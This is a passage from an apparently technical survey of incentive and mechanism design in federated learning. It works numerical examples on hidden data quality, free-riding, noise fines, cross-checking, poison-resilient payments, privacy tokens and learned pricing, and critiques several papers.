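The earlier accuracy curve fits this pattern. Suppose $m$ examples give an accuracy of $1 - 2/\sqrt{m} - 2\theta$, each example costs 0.001, and clients 1 to 4 have types $\theta$ of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Working alone, each client gathers 100 examples, and their payoffs are 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64.

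### The best plan when data quality is public

Capitaine and colleagues assume a benevolent server that maximises the clients' total payoff, provided that no client does worse than it would alone. If types are public, the best plan admits everybody but asks only the clients with the best data to contribute. A client that supplies nothing gets a better model without making the others worse off.

In the example, clients 1 and 2 supply about 162 and 66 examples, and all four clients get a model with accuracy 0.86. Their payoffs add up to 3.22, compared with 2.68 if each trains alone. The two clients with the worst data gain most, while client 1, which has the best data, gains nothing because the server asks it for as much as it will give.

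The exact plan is hard to analyse, so the paper simplifies it by asking every contributor for the most it would accept. The quota of contributor $j$ is then

$$n_j = \text{average quota} + \frac{2a}{c}\left(\theta_j - \text{average type of the contributors}\right)$$

A client with better data has a lower quota, since it would get a better model alone and so has less to gain from the group. In the example, client 1 would supply 189 examples and client 2 would supply 209. (The paper also fixes the total amount of data, which quotas set at the clients' limits rarely match exactly. The example keeps the limits.)

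### What happens when the server asks

Suppose that only the clients know their types. The server asks each client whether it wants to join and what its type is, then applies the simplified plan to the answers. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium where clients do not randomise, the group is either empty or contains only the client with the worst data. A group of one is the same as training alone, so there is no collaboration, however small the differences in data quality are.

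Suppose client 2 claims a type of 0 instead of 0.01. The server then treats clients 1 and 2 as equally good and asks each for 200 examples. It predicts an accuracy of 0.90, but the actual accuracy is 0.89. Client 2 gets $0.89 - 0.20 = 0.69$, which is 0.01 more than it would get alone. Client 1 also gets 0.69, which is 0.01 less than it would get alone, so it leaves.

The proof generalises this. Let $d_j$ be the amount by which contributor $j$ overstates its quality, meaning its true type minus the type it claims. Let $\bar d$ be the average overstatement among contributors, weighted by the data they supply. Each contributor's payoff is then

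$$\text{payoff alone} + 2a\,(d_j - \bar d)$$

The plan leaves contributors with exactly the payoff they would get alone if everyone is honest. When people lie, a contributor comes out ahead only if it exaggerates more than the average contributor. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. A contributor that exaggerates less than average would do better alone, so in equilibrium nobody is below average. This is possible only if all contributors exaggerate by the same amount.
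2. If they do, any contributor can gain by exaggerating slightly more, because that raises its own $d_j$ by more than it raises the average. It stops only when it claims the best type the server will accept.
3. True types differ, so contributors that exaggerate equally make different claims. At most one of them can already be claiming the best type, and any other would want to change its claim. There cannot be two or more contributors in equilibrium.
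4. The plan never relies on one contributor if the group has two or more members, so the group has at most one member.
5. If that member is not the client with the worst data, the worst client can join, claim the best type and gain, because it has more room to exaggerate. Only the worst client can therefore be left.

If all clients claim the best type, the most honest claim comes from the client with the best data, which has no room to exaggerate. The example unravels as follows if the server asks two clients for 200 examples each, starting with clients 1 and 2:

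| Clients asked for data | True accuracy | Payoff of each | Better client's payoff alone | Worse client's payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| **2 and 3** | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| **3 and 4** | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The better client of each pair leaves, until only client 4 remains.

A client can also gain by understating its data quality, because under this plan clients with bad data supply nothing and still get the model. If client 1 claimed the worst type while the others were honest, the server would ask clients 2 and 3 for data, and client 1 would get a model with accuracy 0.87 without supplying any. The proof doesn't rely on this lie, because the small exaggerations already rule out every larger group.

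The theorem uses ordinary Nash equilibrium, not Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so the clients correctly anticipate one another's claims. Only the server lacks information about the clients, and this is enough to destroy the group.

Clients who are paid for quality can also gain by overstating it. In simulations with ten data owners and two image datasets, *Data Assetization via Resources-decoupled Federated Learning* (2025) varied one owner's reported quality from 60 percent below its true value to 60 percent above it. The owner's payoff rose with reported quality throughout that range.

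### Repairing the plan with money

VCG payments, which pay each client for the benefit it brings to the others, would fix the plan. When the server can pay clients, the best arrangement in the example has client 1 supply all the data, about 252 examples at a cost of 0.25. The server would pay it 0.31.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that under their plan some client must always receive money. A contributor ends up no better off than it would be alone, while the other clients gain from its data, so the VCG rule requires a payment to it. A server without money can make a client worse off, for example by giving it a less accurate model, but it cannot make this payment.

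Even with monetary payments, the usual argument for VCG would not apply directly, because it assumes that a client's private information affects only its own payoff. Here, a client's data quality also affects the accuracy that everyone else gets. If the server calculated the benefit to others from the clients' own reports, a client could raise its payment by exaggerating its data quality. The server would have to wait until the model was trained and pay according to the model's measured accuracy. Honesty would then be a client's best choice if the others were honest.

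### Testing a sample instead of asking

Capitaine and colleagues propose a mechanism without money, based on what economists call probabilistic verification. The server checks private information with a test that is usually, but not always, right. It works like this:

1. Each client decides whether to join, without reporting a type.
2. The server takes a small random sample of each member's data and estimates the member's type from it. With high probability, all the estimates are within a known margin $\eta$ of the truth.
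3. To set a client's quota, the server lowers its estimate of that client's type by $\eta$ and raises its estimates of the others' types by $\eta$. It then applies the simplified plan and asks for whatever the quota requires beyond the sample.
4. It trains the model on the contributors' data and discards the samples of clients with no quota.

The third step is included because a client leaves if the server overestimates its type. The server would think the client's data is worse than it is, conclude that the client would do badly alone, and ask it for too much. Both adjustments reduce the client's quota, so any error within the margin benefits the client. In the example, if the estimates were exactly right, a margin of 0.005 would lower the quotas of clients 1 and 2 by about ten examples each. Their payoffs would be about 0.71 and 0.69, slightly more than they would get alone. This surplus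 resembles an information rent, except that the server can reduce it by testing more data.

The mechanism guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is a Nash equilibrium for every client to join, where $\delta$ is a failure probability that the server picks in advance. Clients cannot manipulate the quotas with false reports because they make no reports, and they don't need to know their own types. But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to join, since a client that joins an empty group gets what it would get alone. Capitaine and colleagues leave open whether a mechanism could make joining the best choice whatever the others do. One step in their proof is also loose, because the server adjusts the estimates differently for each client, which makes the quotas add up to less than planned, while the proof treats the total as unchanged.

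### What the test requires

The server needs some examples from the target to compare with the clients' samples. For binary classification, the paper suggests reversing all the labels in a client's sample and training a classifier on the reversed sample and the target examples together. If the client's data agrees with the target, the reversed labels contradict the target examples, and no classifier can fit both. If the classifier fits both, the client's original labels must conflict with the target. The client's estimated type is one minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two sets.

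Clients also have to hand over a sample of their raw data, which federated learning normally avoids, and the sample must be random. Otherwise, a hospital could pass the test by sending its fifty cleanest scans and then supply worse ones.

The hardest requirement is to keep the sample small enough not to drive away clients that contribute nothing to the model, since they still bear the cost of the test. The paper limits the sample to the amount a client would gather alone, minus $2a/c$ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible types. In the example, this is $100 - 2000 \times 0.03 = 40$ examples. If types could differ by 0.05 or more, the limit would be zero and no test would be possible.

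A sample of 40 is also too small for the paper's error guarantee to be useful. With the suggested estimator, the guaranteed margin $\eta$ is at least $\alpha(1+40)^{-1/2}$, or about 0.16 in the example. The best and worst clients differ by only 0.03, so the server cannot use the guarantee to tell them apart.

Changing the numbers would not solve this problem. Let $\underline{n}$ be the number of examples that a client gathers alone. The limit on the sample is above zero only if the range of possible types is less than $\gamma\alpha(1+\underline{n})^{-\gamma}$. The sample must be smaller than $\underline{n}$, so the guaranteed margin is more than $\alpha(1+\underline{n})^{-\gamma}$. As long as $\gamma$ is at most 1, as it is in the paper's examples, the margin is larger than the range of types. The server then learns nothing about quality from the guarantee that it did not already know from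 the range.

This problem affects the suggested estimator but not the theorem, which assumes only that some estimator with a known margin exists. In practice, estimates are often much more accurate than their worst-case guarantees, so the test might still work, but the paper has no experiments that test this.

### Why the theorem condemns one scheme and not every scheme

The scheme that unravels is fragile because it takes the entire gain from every contributor, as accuracy shaping does. Even a tiny exaggeration by one client leaves another with less than it would get alone.

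A simpler scheme does much better in the example. The server ignores types and requires 100 examples from every member, so clients have no reason to lie about their types. The four clients get a model with accuracy $1 - 0.10 - 0.03 = 0.87$. Each has a payoff of 0.77, so even client 1 is better off than it would be alone. The total payoff is 3.08, or 96 percent of what the best plan achieves when types are public.

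As in the used-car market, this scheme loses its best clients only if quality varies enough relative to the gains from pooling. If the four types are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the shared model would have an accuracy of 0.75, but client 1 could reach 0.80 alone, so it leaves. The remaining three would get 0.68, and client 2 leaves because it could reach 0.70 alone. Clients 3 and 4 stay together because their shared model reaches 0.61, while alone they would reach 0.60 and 0.50.

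Clients 1 and 2 would now do better by starting their own federation, which would have an accuracy of 0.81. Individual rationality (IR) doesn't prevent such joint departures, because it only requires that each client do at least as well in the group as it would training alone. Capitaine and colleagues list protection against joint departures as a goal for future work. They also want to relax the assumption that all clients weigh accuracy against cost in the same way.

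Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, study a game without quotas or reports, in which each client has a fixed dataset and chooses between joining and training alone. Each wants a model for its own data, so no client's data is better than another's in general, only more or less similar. The clients are spaced evenly along a line, with a distance $\Delta$ between neighbours. A client in a group of $k$ has a loss of

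$$\frac{A}{kn} + \text{its distance from the group's average}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples each client has and $A$ is a constant. Alone, its loss is $A/n$.

In equilibrium, either nobody joins or a block of roughly $2A/(n\Delta)$ neighbouring clients does. With 25 clients, 100 examples each and $A = 790$, a distance of $\Delta = 1$ gives a block of 15. All 25 join if the distance is below about 0.63, and the block shrinks to a single client only if it exceeds 7.9. Differences in the clients' data therefore make the group smaller but rarely prevent it from forming.

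If the server knows how useful each client's data is to the others, and can use payments, the clients that leave may be the ones it would want to leave. Alkarmi and colleagues extend their marginal prices to clients whose data harms others, such as hospitals with incompatible labelling rules. Under certain technical conditions, a client facing these prices does worse than it would alone exactly when its data does more harm than good to the others. Payments based on the Shapley value separate helpful from harmful clients less clearly. In their simulations, a client whose data did mild harm stayed because it was compensated for the harm it suffered from the others' data. Both kinds of payment require the server to know how relevant each dataset is to each task, and Capitaine and colleagues assume it does not.

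### Checking quality without a trusted sample

Servers that buy data or models have a similar problem. According to *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025), buyers want to judge data quality before they pay, while sellers fear that buyers will copy the data. The paper describes an urgent need for methods that assess quality without revealing the data.

Another approach makes the reward depend on the quality of what a client submits. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) extends the contribution game of Karimireddy and colleagues, in which clients report their data honestly, to clients who can fabricate or alter it. The server scores each client's submission and uses the score to decide how much of the others' data the client receives. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far apart two samples are, so the scheme can use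 the clients' own submissions instead of a trusted sample. Submitting real data is then an equilibrium, but this guarantee is weaker than a trusted sample would give, because a client's best choice depends on the others being honest.

Such schemes may have to give up some efficiency to keep participants honest. In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024), participants have different costs for sampling from several sources and may lie about what they found. Severe penalties may be needed to deter lying, but they also make the results less useful to honest participants. With $m$ participants, the best equilibrium can be worse than full cooperation by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{m}$, and the paper shows that this worst case is unavoidable.

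## Clients whose effort and honesty the server cannot see

A server can test a sample of a client's data before training because the data stays the same. It cannot test effort in advance, since the client decides in every round whether to train, how many examples to use and how much noise to add. The server sees only the update, which may not come from training at all.

### Why a payment per update buys empty work

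Organisations that train a model together usually rely on contracts that oblige each member to train. Nakamura (2026) points out in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* that these contracts don't verify that members do so. A client can easily fake an update by taking the difference between the last two versions of the shared model and adding it to the current one, which looks like one more step in the same direction.

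In one of Nakamura's tests on handwritten digits, 30 percent of the clients trained for two rounds, then stopped and sent fake updates made from old shared models. Against these fakes, an existing detector had an F1 score of about 0.2, where 1 means no missed fakes and no false alarms. Nakamura's detector makes the same fakes itself and looks for clients whose updates resemble them. Its average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings, provided that fewer than half of the clients were free-riding.

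Even a good check leaves the server paying more than the work costs. In an invented example, training costs a client 2, which everybody knows. A real update passes the server's check 90 percent of the time and a fake passes 50 percent of the time. If the server pays $P$ for each update that passes, the client trains only if

$$0.9P - 2 \ge 0.5P, \qquad P \ge 5$$

At $P = 5$ the client makes an average profit of 2.5, even though the server knows its cost. A server that could watch the client train would pay 2. If fakes passed the check only 10 percent of the time, a payment of 2.5 would be enough and the profit would fall to 0.25. The server could also recover the profit with an entry fee, like the registration fee in Tian and colleagues' contract, if clients can afford to pay in advance and accept the risk of failing the check.

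### Fining clients for noise

Some clients do train but hide the result under noise to protect their privacy. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* gives client $i$ a privacy sensitivity $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. The client chooses the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its noise to minimise

$$(1-\alpha_i)\times\text{model error} + \alpha_i\,\frac{k}{\sigma_i}$$

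where $k$ is a constant. The second term is its loss of privacy. Each client keeps the whole privacy benefit of its own noise but bears only part of the harm to the model. The paper proves that the price of anarchy, the worst ratio between the total cost of selfish choices and the lowest possible total, has no upper limit.

In an example with 16 equally sensitive clients, the constants are scaled so that each client's cost is the error plus $1/\sigma_i$. If every client adds noise $\sigma$, the error is $\sigma/\sqrt{16}$, ignoring a smaller term in the paper's error bound. By the paper's formulas, clients acting selfishly each add noise 8, while the best level for the group is 2. Each client's cost is $2 + 0.125 = 2.125$ at noise 8 and $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ at noise 2.

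The server cannot see the noise, but it can see how far each update lies from the average of all updates. It fines client $i$

$$\beta_i \times (\text{distance from the average})^2$$

and refunds a flat amount so that the payments balance on average. In the example, the right $\beta$ is 1/15. A client that adds noise of 2 expects a fine of 0.25 and gets it back through the refund. If it raised its noise to 8, it would expect a fine of about 3.8 and save only 0.375 in lost privacy. The average is itself noisy, but this doesn't matter, because a client can influence only its own distance from it.

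To set $\beta_i$, the server has to know how sensitive each client is. If this is private, the server asks clients to report it, as described earlier. The paper works this out for two types. The reported type determines the size of the fine, and each client also gets a reward, which is larger when the total number of low-sensitivity reports is likely under the prior. According to the paper, clients then report truthfully and add the same noise as when types are known, so the server loses nothing when types are hidden. The flat payment recovers the rewards on average. The paper does not require each client to do better than it would alone, so no client can demand extra payment by threatening to leave.

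The argument that clients can't gain by lying is weak because it relies on others of the same type lying too, which would reduce everyone's reward. For truthful reporting to be a Nash equilibrium, the server must ensure that no client can gain by lying while all the others stay honest.

The efficiency result also depends on a doubtful benchmark. In the paper's formula, the best noise is inversely proportional to sensitivity, so with the simulation's sensitivities of 0.25 and 0.75, the clients that care most about privacy add a third as much noise as the others. The formula comes from setting derivatives to zero, which here does not find the minimum. If four of the 16 clients in the example added noise of 1 and the server ignored the other twelve, the error would still be 0.5, but the total cost would be 12 instead of 16. Ignoring twelve clients looks harmless because the error formula counts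 noise and gives no value to the clients' data. The fines do move clients to the paper's target, which is much better than the selfish outcome but isn't the optimum.

The fine also assumes that honest updates differ only because of noise. Suppose a hospital treats unusual patients, so its update would lie 4 units from the average even without noise. It would pay an extra $16/15 \approx 1.07$ per round, which is more than its whole cost in the example. Its best level of noise doesn't change, but it has a good reason to leave, or to move its update towards the average and remove what was unusual about its data. The scheme also doesn't discourage clients from skipping training, because a client that sends back the shared model unchanged loses no privacy and lies close to the average, especially late in training when updates are small.

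### Checking each submission against the others

Honest behaviour is harder to enforce when clients can invent data. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies clients that all want to estimate the same average and share measurements instead of model updates. Each measurement has a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and costs $c$, and each client minimises its squared error plus what it spends. Costs are equal and public, so only the clients' actions are hidden.

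Suppose there are 16 clients, with $\sigma = 10$ and $c = 0.01$. A client working alone takes $\sigma/\sqrt{c} = 100$ measurements and has a cost of 2, half from error and half from measuring. The group does best if each client takes 25 measurements and shares them all, which lowers each client's cost to 0.5. But a client that took none would still get the other 375 measurements, and its cost would be 0.27. If the server requires 25 measurements in return for the pool, the client can submit 25 made-up numbers and leave them out of its own estimate.

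In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the server treats each client as follows:

1. It picks 25 of the other clients' measurements at random and returns them unchanged.
2. It compares their average with the average of the client's own submission.
3. It adds noise to the remaining 350 measurements, in proportion to the gap between the two averages, and returns them with the size of the noise.

The client then combines everything it has, giving noisy measurements less weight. Solving the paper's equation for 16 clients gives noise with a standard deviation of about 6.6 times the gap. If a client invents its numbers and misses the true average by 20, the 350 measurements become almost useless. The client's squared error is then about 3.7, so it would have done better alone. Taking five real measurements and generating twenty more from them doesn't help either, because the average is still only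 as accurate as five measurements allow.

Chen and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every client to take its 25 measurements and report them truthfully. Every client does at least as well as it would alone, and the total cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

| | Total measurements | Total cost of the 16 clients |
|---|---|---|
| **Each client works alone** | 1,600 | 32 |
| **Free pooling, in equilibrium** | 100 | 17 |
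| **Cross-checking** | 400 | 14.3 |
| **25 measurements or no access, if nobody can fabricate** | 400 | 8 |

The last two rows differ only because clients can lie. Under accuracy shaping with known costs, the server never has to carry out its threat, but under cross-checking it adds noise even when everyone is honest. Two honest averages of 25 measurements typically differ by about 2.8, so the typical noise has a standard deviation of nearly 19, compared with 10 for a single measurement. Cross-checking is only a little better than free pooling for 16 clients, but for 100 clients the total cost would be 101 under free pooling and at most 40 under cross-checking.

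The server can do better if it controls how clients use the result. If it puts its own estimate directly into each client's application, as a federated server might install a model on a phone, clients can't reweight the data. Chen and colleagues show that the total can then come as close to the minimum as the designer likes.

When clients have different costs, there may not be enough data to check against, because the plan with the lowest total cost gives most of the work to the lowest-cost client. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* therefore asks some higher-cost clients to collect more than they would under that plan. The total cost is at most eight times that of the best individually rational plan if, for each quantity, every client would gain from sharing data on that quantity alone. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens to the $\sqrt{m}$ factor mentioned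 earlier. Clients' costs are still public in this version.

All these guarantees depend on the other clients being honest. The same paper proves that if honesty is to be each client's best choice whatever the others do, each client must bear at least half the cost it would have working alone. In the example this comes to at least 16 in total, which is worse than cross-checking. Payments don't remove the problem. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) considers a seller whose rivals have all made up their data. The rivals' submissions contain no information about the true average, so no payment rule can make real measurements more profitable than invented ones, and the seller collects no real data.

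An honest client whose data differs from everyone else's looks dishonest to the server. If a hospital's patients really average 4 units more than everyone else's, the expected squared gap rises from 8 to 24, so the server adds noise with three times the variance. The 2024 version lets clients specialise in different quantities, but still assumes that each quantity has the same true value for all clients. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* drops the assumption that the data is normally distributed and tests the idea on text and images.

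### Paying for agreement between updates

Federated servers receive updates rather than measurements, so they need a different comparison. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) reduces each update to signs, with a plus for each parameter the client wants to raise and a minus for each one it wants to lower. The server pairs two clients and pays them when their signs for the same parameter match. It subtracts the same amount if their signs for two different, randomly chosen parameters match. A client that always sends a plus sign gains nothing on average, because it matches just as often in both comparisons.

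If plus and minus are equally common and each honest client has the right sign 70 percent of the time, two honest clients agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ percent of parameters. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so they earn the difference, 0.08 per parameter. A random update earns nothing, and one with all its signs reversed loses 0.08. Witt and colleagues prove, for two equally likely signs and symmetric errors, that honesty is profitable as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. When they simulated clients adapting language models to general text, finance, medicine and code, free-riders earned about zero and clients that reversed their signs had large losses.

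Uneven data reduces the reward but doesn't make it negative, provided that each client's signs are right more than half the time. In the example, a client with unusual data that is right 55 percent of the time would earn 0.02 per parameter, a quarter of what the others earn for the same work. The payment has to be large enough to cover that client's training costs too. Witt and colleagues define idleness as sending a zero or random update, which leaves out a client that copies the last change in the shared model. Such a client would probably agree with its peers more often than chance and collect a reward without training.

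### Testing updates for poison

A server with some trusted data can check a client's update without relying on other clients. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* gives the server 200 correctly labelled examples, since it knows only the probability $f$ that a client is malicious. The server runs each updated model on these examples and measures its loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answers less probability. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes its update in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Training costs 2, so an honest client earns 8 when it passes, and on average it gains from taking part if it passes more than a fifth of the time.

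The experiment had 100 clients with uneven shares of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes), and ran for 40 rounds. Malicious clients trained on wrong labels, with each class shifted by one. The paper compares the scheme with federated averaging and with Krum, a method that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

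| | MNIST, 30% malicious | MNIST, 50% malicious | FashionMNIST, 30% malicious | FashionMNIST, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federated averaging** | 95.3 | 43.5 | 80.7 | 35.4 |
| **Krum** | 85.3 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 0.3 |
| **Payment after a test** | 97.0 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 80.7 |

Krum's 0.3 percent accuracy is far below the 10 percent expected from guessing, which suggests it picked an update trained on the shifted labels.

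The malicious clients in the experiment attacked in every round whatever it cost them, so the results show that the test filters out bad updates but not that the payments deter anyone. The payment rule also does not use the probability $f$. A server that knew every client's type would ignore the malicious ones, but the table suggests this would hardly improve accuracy.

The test is too lenient to catch free-riders. A model that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, which is below 2.5. So a client could send back an untrained model in the first round, or the server's own model in later ones, and earn 10 without spending 2 on training. A stricter threshold would catch more free-riders but also reject more honest clients whose data covers only a few classes. Even with a threshold of 2.5, the average honest profit was between 7.56 and 7.79 instead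 of 8, so 2 to 4 percent of honest updates failed. The paper doesn't report whether the same clients failed repeatedly. If they did, the scheme would drive away the clients with the most unusual data, even though it pays the average client well.

### Tokens for adding less noise

Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, replace money with tokens that can only buy the shared model. Each client adds noise to its own updates and chooses one privacy level $\epsilon$ for all of training, where a larger $\epsilon$ means less noise. The server wants $\epsilon$ to be at least $\epsilon_a$. In the simplest version, a client with exactly $\epsilon_a$ earns just enough tokens each round to buy the new model, and a client with a smaller $\epsilon$ earns too few. Tokens expire after one round, and clients may not train on an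 old model, so a client with too few tokens can't save up and has to leave.

Any client that takes part therefore chooses exactly $\epsilon_a$, since a larger $\epsilon$ would reduce its privacy with no benefit. It stays as long as the latest improvement in the model is worth more to it than the privacy it loses in a round. Improvements shrink as training goes on, so if $\epsilon_a$ is too high, clients leave before the model is fully trained.

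In a simulation with three clients and 50 rounds on handwritten digits, all three clients left after round 10 when the server required $\epsilon = 25$ and at round 42 when it required 17. They stayed to the end at 15. In another version, the server splits clients into two groups that take turns, so each client gets two rounds of improvement for one round of lost privacy. With ten clients and $\epsilon = 20$, training then ran to the end instead of stopping at round 28. These levels offer little formal protection, since even at $\epsilon = 15$ a given update can be more than three million times as likely under one dataset as under another.

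Pagoti and colleagues stress that the server needs no information about clients' privacy costs. This is true of the token rule, but the server still has to choose $\epsilon_a$, and in the simulation it does so using the clients' value and cost functions, which are the same for every client. If costs differed and were private, a single requirement would push out the most privacy-sensitive clients first.

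The larger gap is that the server awards tokens based on the $\epsilon$ a client states. Pagoti and colleagues argue that clients won't overstate it because they would gain no money and the model would suffer. But these clients want the model, and tokens buy it. The paper's analysis also assumes a federation so large that one client can't noticeably improve the model by adding less noise, so a client could hardly do much damage by adding more. A client could therefore claim an $\epsilon$ of 15, add the noise for 1, and receive every new model. The fines on distance from the average address this kind of lie, and combining them with tokens would be a natural fix.

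Awarding tokens is fair to clients with unusual data, since the award doesn't depend on what an update looks like. Pagoti and colleagues tested clients that all had the same mix of digits, clients that each had different digits, and a combination of the two. When each client had different digits, results became erratic as the number of clients grew. With three such clients, accuracy on all ten digits dropped sharply once they stopped receiving the shared model, because each had only its own digits to train on. Clients like these gain the most from staying, so they have the most reason to accept a high $\epsilon_a$ or to lie about meeting it.

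## Estimating hidden costs over repeated rounds, and secrets on the server's side

A server needs some idea of the clients' costs to choose which privacy level earns tokens or which deals to put in a contract menu. Most of the schemes so far assume a known distribution of these costs, the common prior. A server without a common prior can make an offer, count how many clients accept, and adjust the next offer.

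### Trying rewards and counting acceptances

In an invented example, an update is worth 10 to the server and a new client arrives in each round. The cost is 2 for 10 percent of clients, 4 for 40 percent, 6 for 20 percent, 8 for 20 percent, and 12 for the remaining 10 percent. The server knows neither a client's cost nor this distribution. A client accepts any reward that covers its cost.

| Reward offered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
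|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clients who accept** | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **Server's average gain per client** | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

If the server tries each reward 50 times, it gains 2.1 per client on average. With the best reward it would have gained 3.0, so it gives up about 180 over the 200 trials. After these trials, it will still mistake 6 for the best reward about a third of the time, because the gains at 4 and 6 are so close, but it then loses only 0.2 per client. The server can lose less while it learns by making fewer offers at rewards that already look poor. Statisticians call the problem of choosing among options while still learning their value a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds.

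However well the server learns, it cannot gain more than 3.0 per client this way, because it learns the distribution of costs from trials on new clients but not the cost of the next client. If it knew each client's cost, it would pay exactly that cost and gain 4.4 on average. The server can do better than 3.0 only if the same clients come back, since it can then learn each one's cost, but clients who come back have a reason to mislead it.

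### A privacy-pricing game in which both sides learn

Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Trade Privacy for Utility*, study clients that add noise to their updates and a server that pays them to add less. The server does not know how much each client minds losing privacy, and the clients do not know how much the server can afford. Both sides use reinforcement learning, which means repeating the game and shifting towards the moves that have paid best. Each repetition has four parts:

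1. **State.** The client looks at the payment it got last time. The server looks at how much noise each client left out last time.
2. **Action.** The client picks one of 13 levels of noise reduction, and the server picks one of 33 payments for each client.
3. **Reward.** The client gets its payment minus its loss of privacy. The server gets the quality of the clients' models minus what it pays, with a weight on each.
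4. **Update.** Each side revises its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what action $a$ is worth in state $s$, counting later rounds as well as this one.

The update rule is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[F + \phi \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $F$ is the payoff just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\eta$ is the speed of learning and $\phi$ is the weight on the future, which the experiments set at 0.8. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.2, the old estimate is 0.5, the payoff is 0.4 and the best estimate for the new state is 1.0. The new estimate is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.64$.

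The client picks its level at random, and each of the 13 levels starts with a probability of about 7.7 percent. After each round, the client raises the probability of the level with the highest estimate. At first, the increase is 2 percentage points if the client is doing better than its average strategy would, and 4 points if it is doing worse. The larger increase is meant to keep the two sides from cycling through the same strategies in response to each other.

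In a test with 100 clients and a dataset of handwritten digits, the clients added less and less noise while the payments fell, until both settled. Learning was faster than with ordinary Q-learning, which uses the same estimates without the changing step, and the model was better than when both sides acted greedily. Wang and colleagues did not compare this result with the case where the server knows the clients' privacy costs, so the experiment does not show how much the server still loses by not knowing them.

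The printed payoffs also contain a mistake that could affect the result. They make a client's privacy loss rise as it adds noise, when the loss should fall. A client with this payoff would reduce its noise even without payment. If the simulation used the formula as printed, the fall in payments is unsurprising.

### Coming close to the equilibrium with known costs

Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT*, do compare their learning scheme with a complete-information benchmark. Their clients are factory devices (IIoT stands for the industrial internet of things). The server offers client $i$ a reward rate $r_i$, and the client chooses $\theta_i$, the length of the cycle in which it refreshes its data. Its payoff is

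$$r_i \ln\frac{1}{\theta_i} - \frac{\sigma_i}{\theta_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is its private unit cost. The client's best cycle is $\sigma_i/r_i$. A server that knows $\sigma_i$ can therefore solve the one-shot Stackelberg game and work out its best rate.

Without that knowledge, the server and every client each train two neural networks. The "actor" takes in the rates and cycles of recent rounds and picks the next move, which can be any number in a range. The "critic" estimates the long-run value of that move. After each round, a party stores what it observed, what it did and its own payoff in the game, which serves as the reward. It then draws a random batch of stored rounds and moves the critic's estimates towards the payoff received plus the discounted estimate for the following round. It also adjusts the actor towards moves that the critic rates more highly.

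In simulations with 5 to 25 clients, Li and colleagues' method kept the server's payoff close to its equilibrium value with known costs, while three other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave visibly lower payoffs. They plot these results but don't report the size of the gap. Their main reported gain, at least 23.7 percent, is over other incentive schemes with the same budget.

There are two reasons not to make much of this closeness. One is that the game hardly needs learning. A client knows its own cost and can calculate its best cycle directly. A server that knows the form of the payoff can then work out the client's cost from a single answer. If it offers a rate of 1 and the client chooses a cycle of 4, the cost must be 4, unless the client has hit a limit on cycle length.

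The other problem is that no client would want to take part. In the simulation the basic unit of time is 1 and a cycle has to be longer than that, so the logarithm is negative and the "reward" is a charge. A client with a cost of 4 that faces a rate of 1 does best with a cycle of 4, but it then pays the server 1.39 and bears a cost of 1, so it would be better off staying out. The learning scheme therefore approaches an equilibrium that violates individual rationality (IR).

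*A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* has clients use trial and error to set budgets for the workers they hire to collect data. Each client hires between 5 and 20 workers and does not know how much data they will collect for a given budget. It first tries half of the largest possible budget. If the workers collect more than it needs, it searches the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half, repeating this until the amount is about right. The workers use reinforcement learning to decide when to stop, based on how tired they are and how much money is left.

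The clients then openly report their cost per example to the server, so the server never has to estimate a hidden cost. According to the paper, the payoffs approach those of the theoretical equilibrium, but again it gives no figure.

### The ratchet effect

In all these schemes, what a client does in one round affects what the server offers in later rounds. Economists who study repeated contracts call this problem the ratchet effect. The term is associated with planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, and so had a reason not to beat it.

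The client in the earlier menu example has a unit cost of 1 or 2 with equal odds, and the server now buys from it twice. In the best one-round menu, a low-cost client supplies 16 units for 17.78 and a high-cost client supplies 1.78 units for 3.56. A low-cost client that takes the large deal in the first round makes a profit of 1.78 but reveals its cost. In the second round, the server offers it 16 for 16 units, so it makes no profit.

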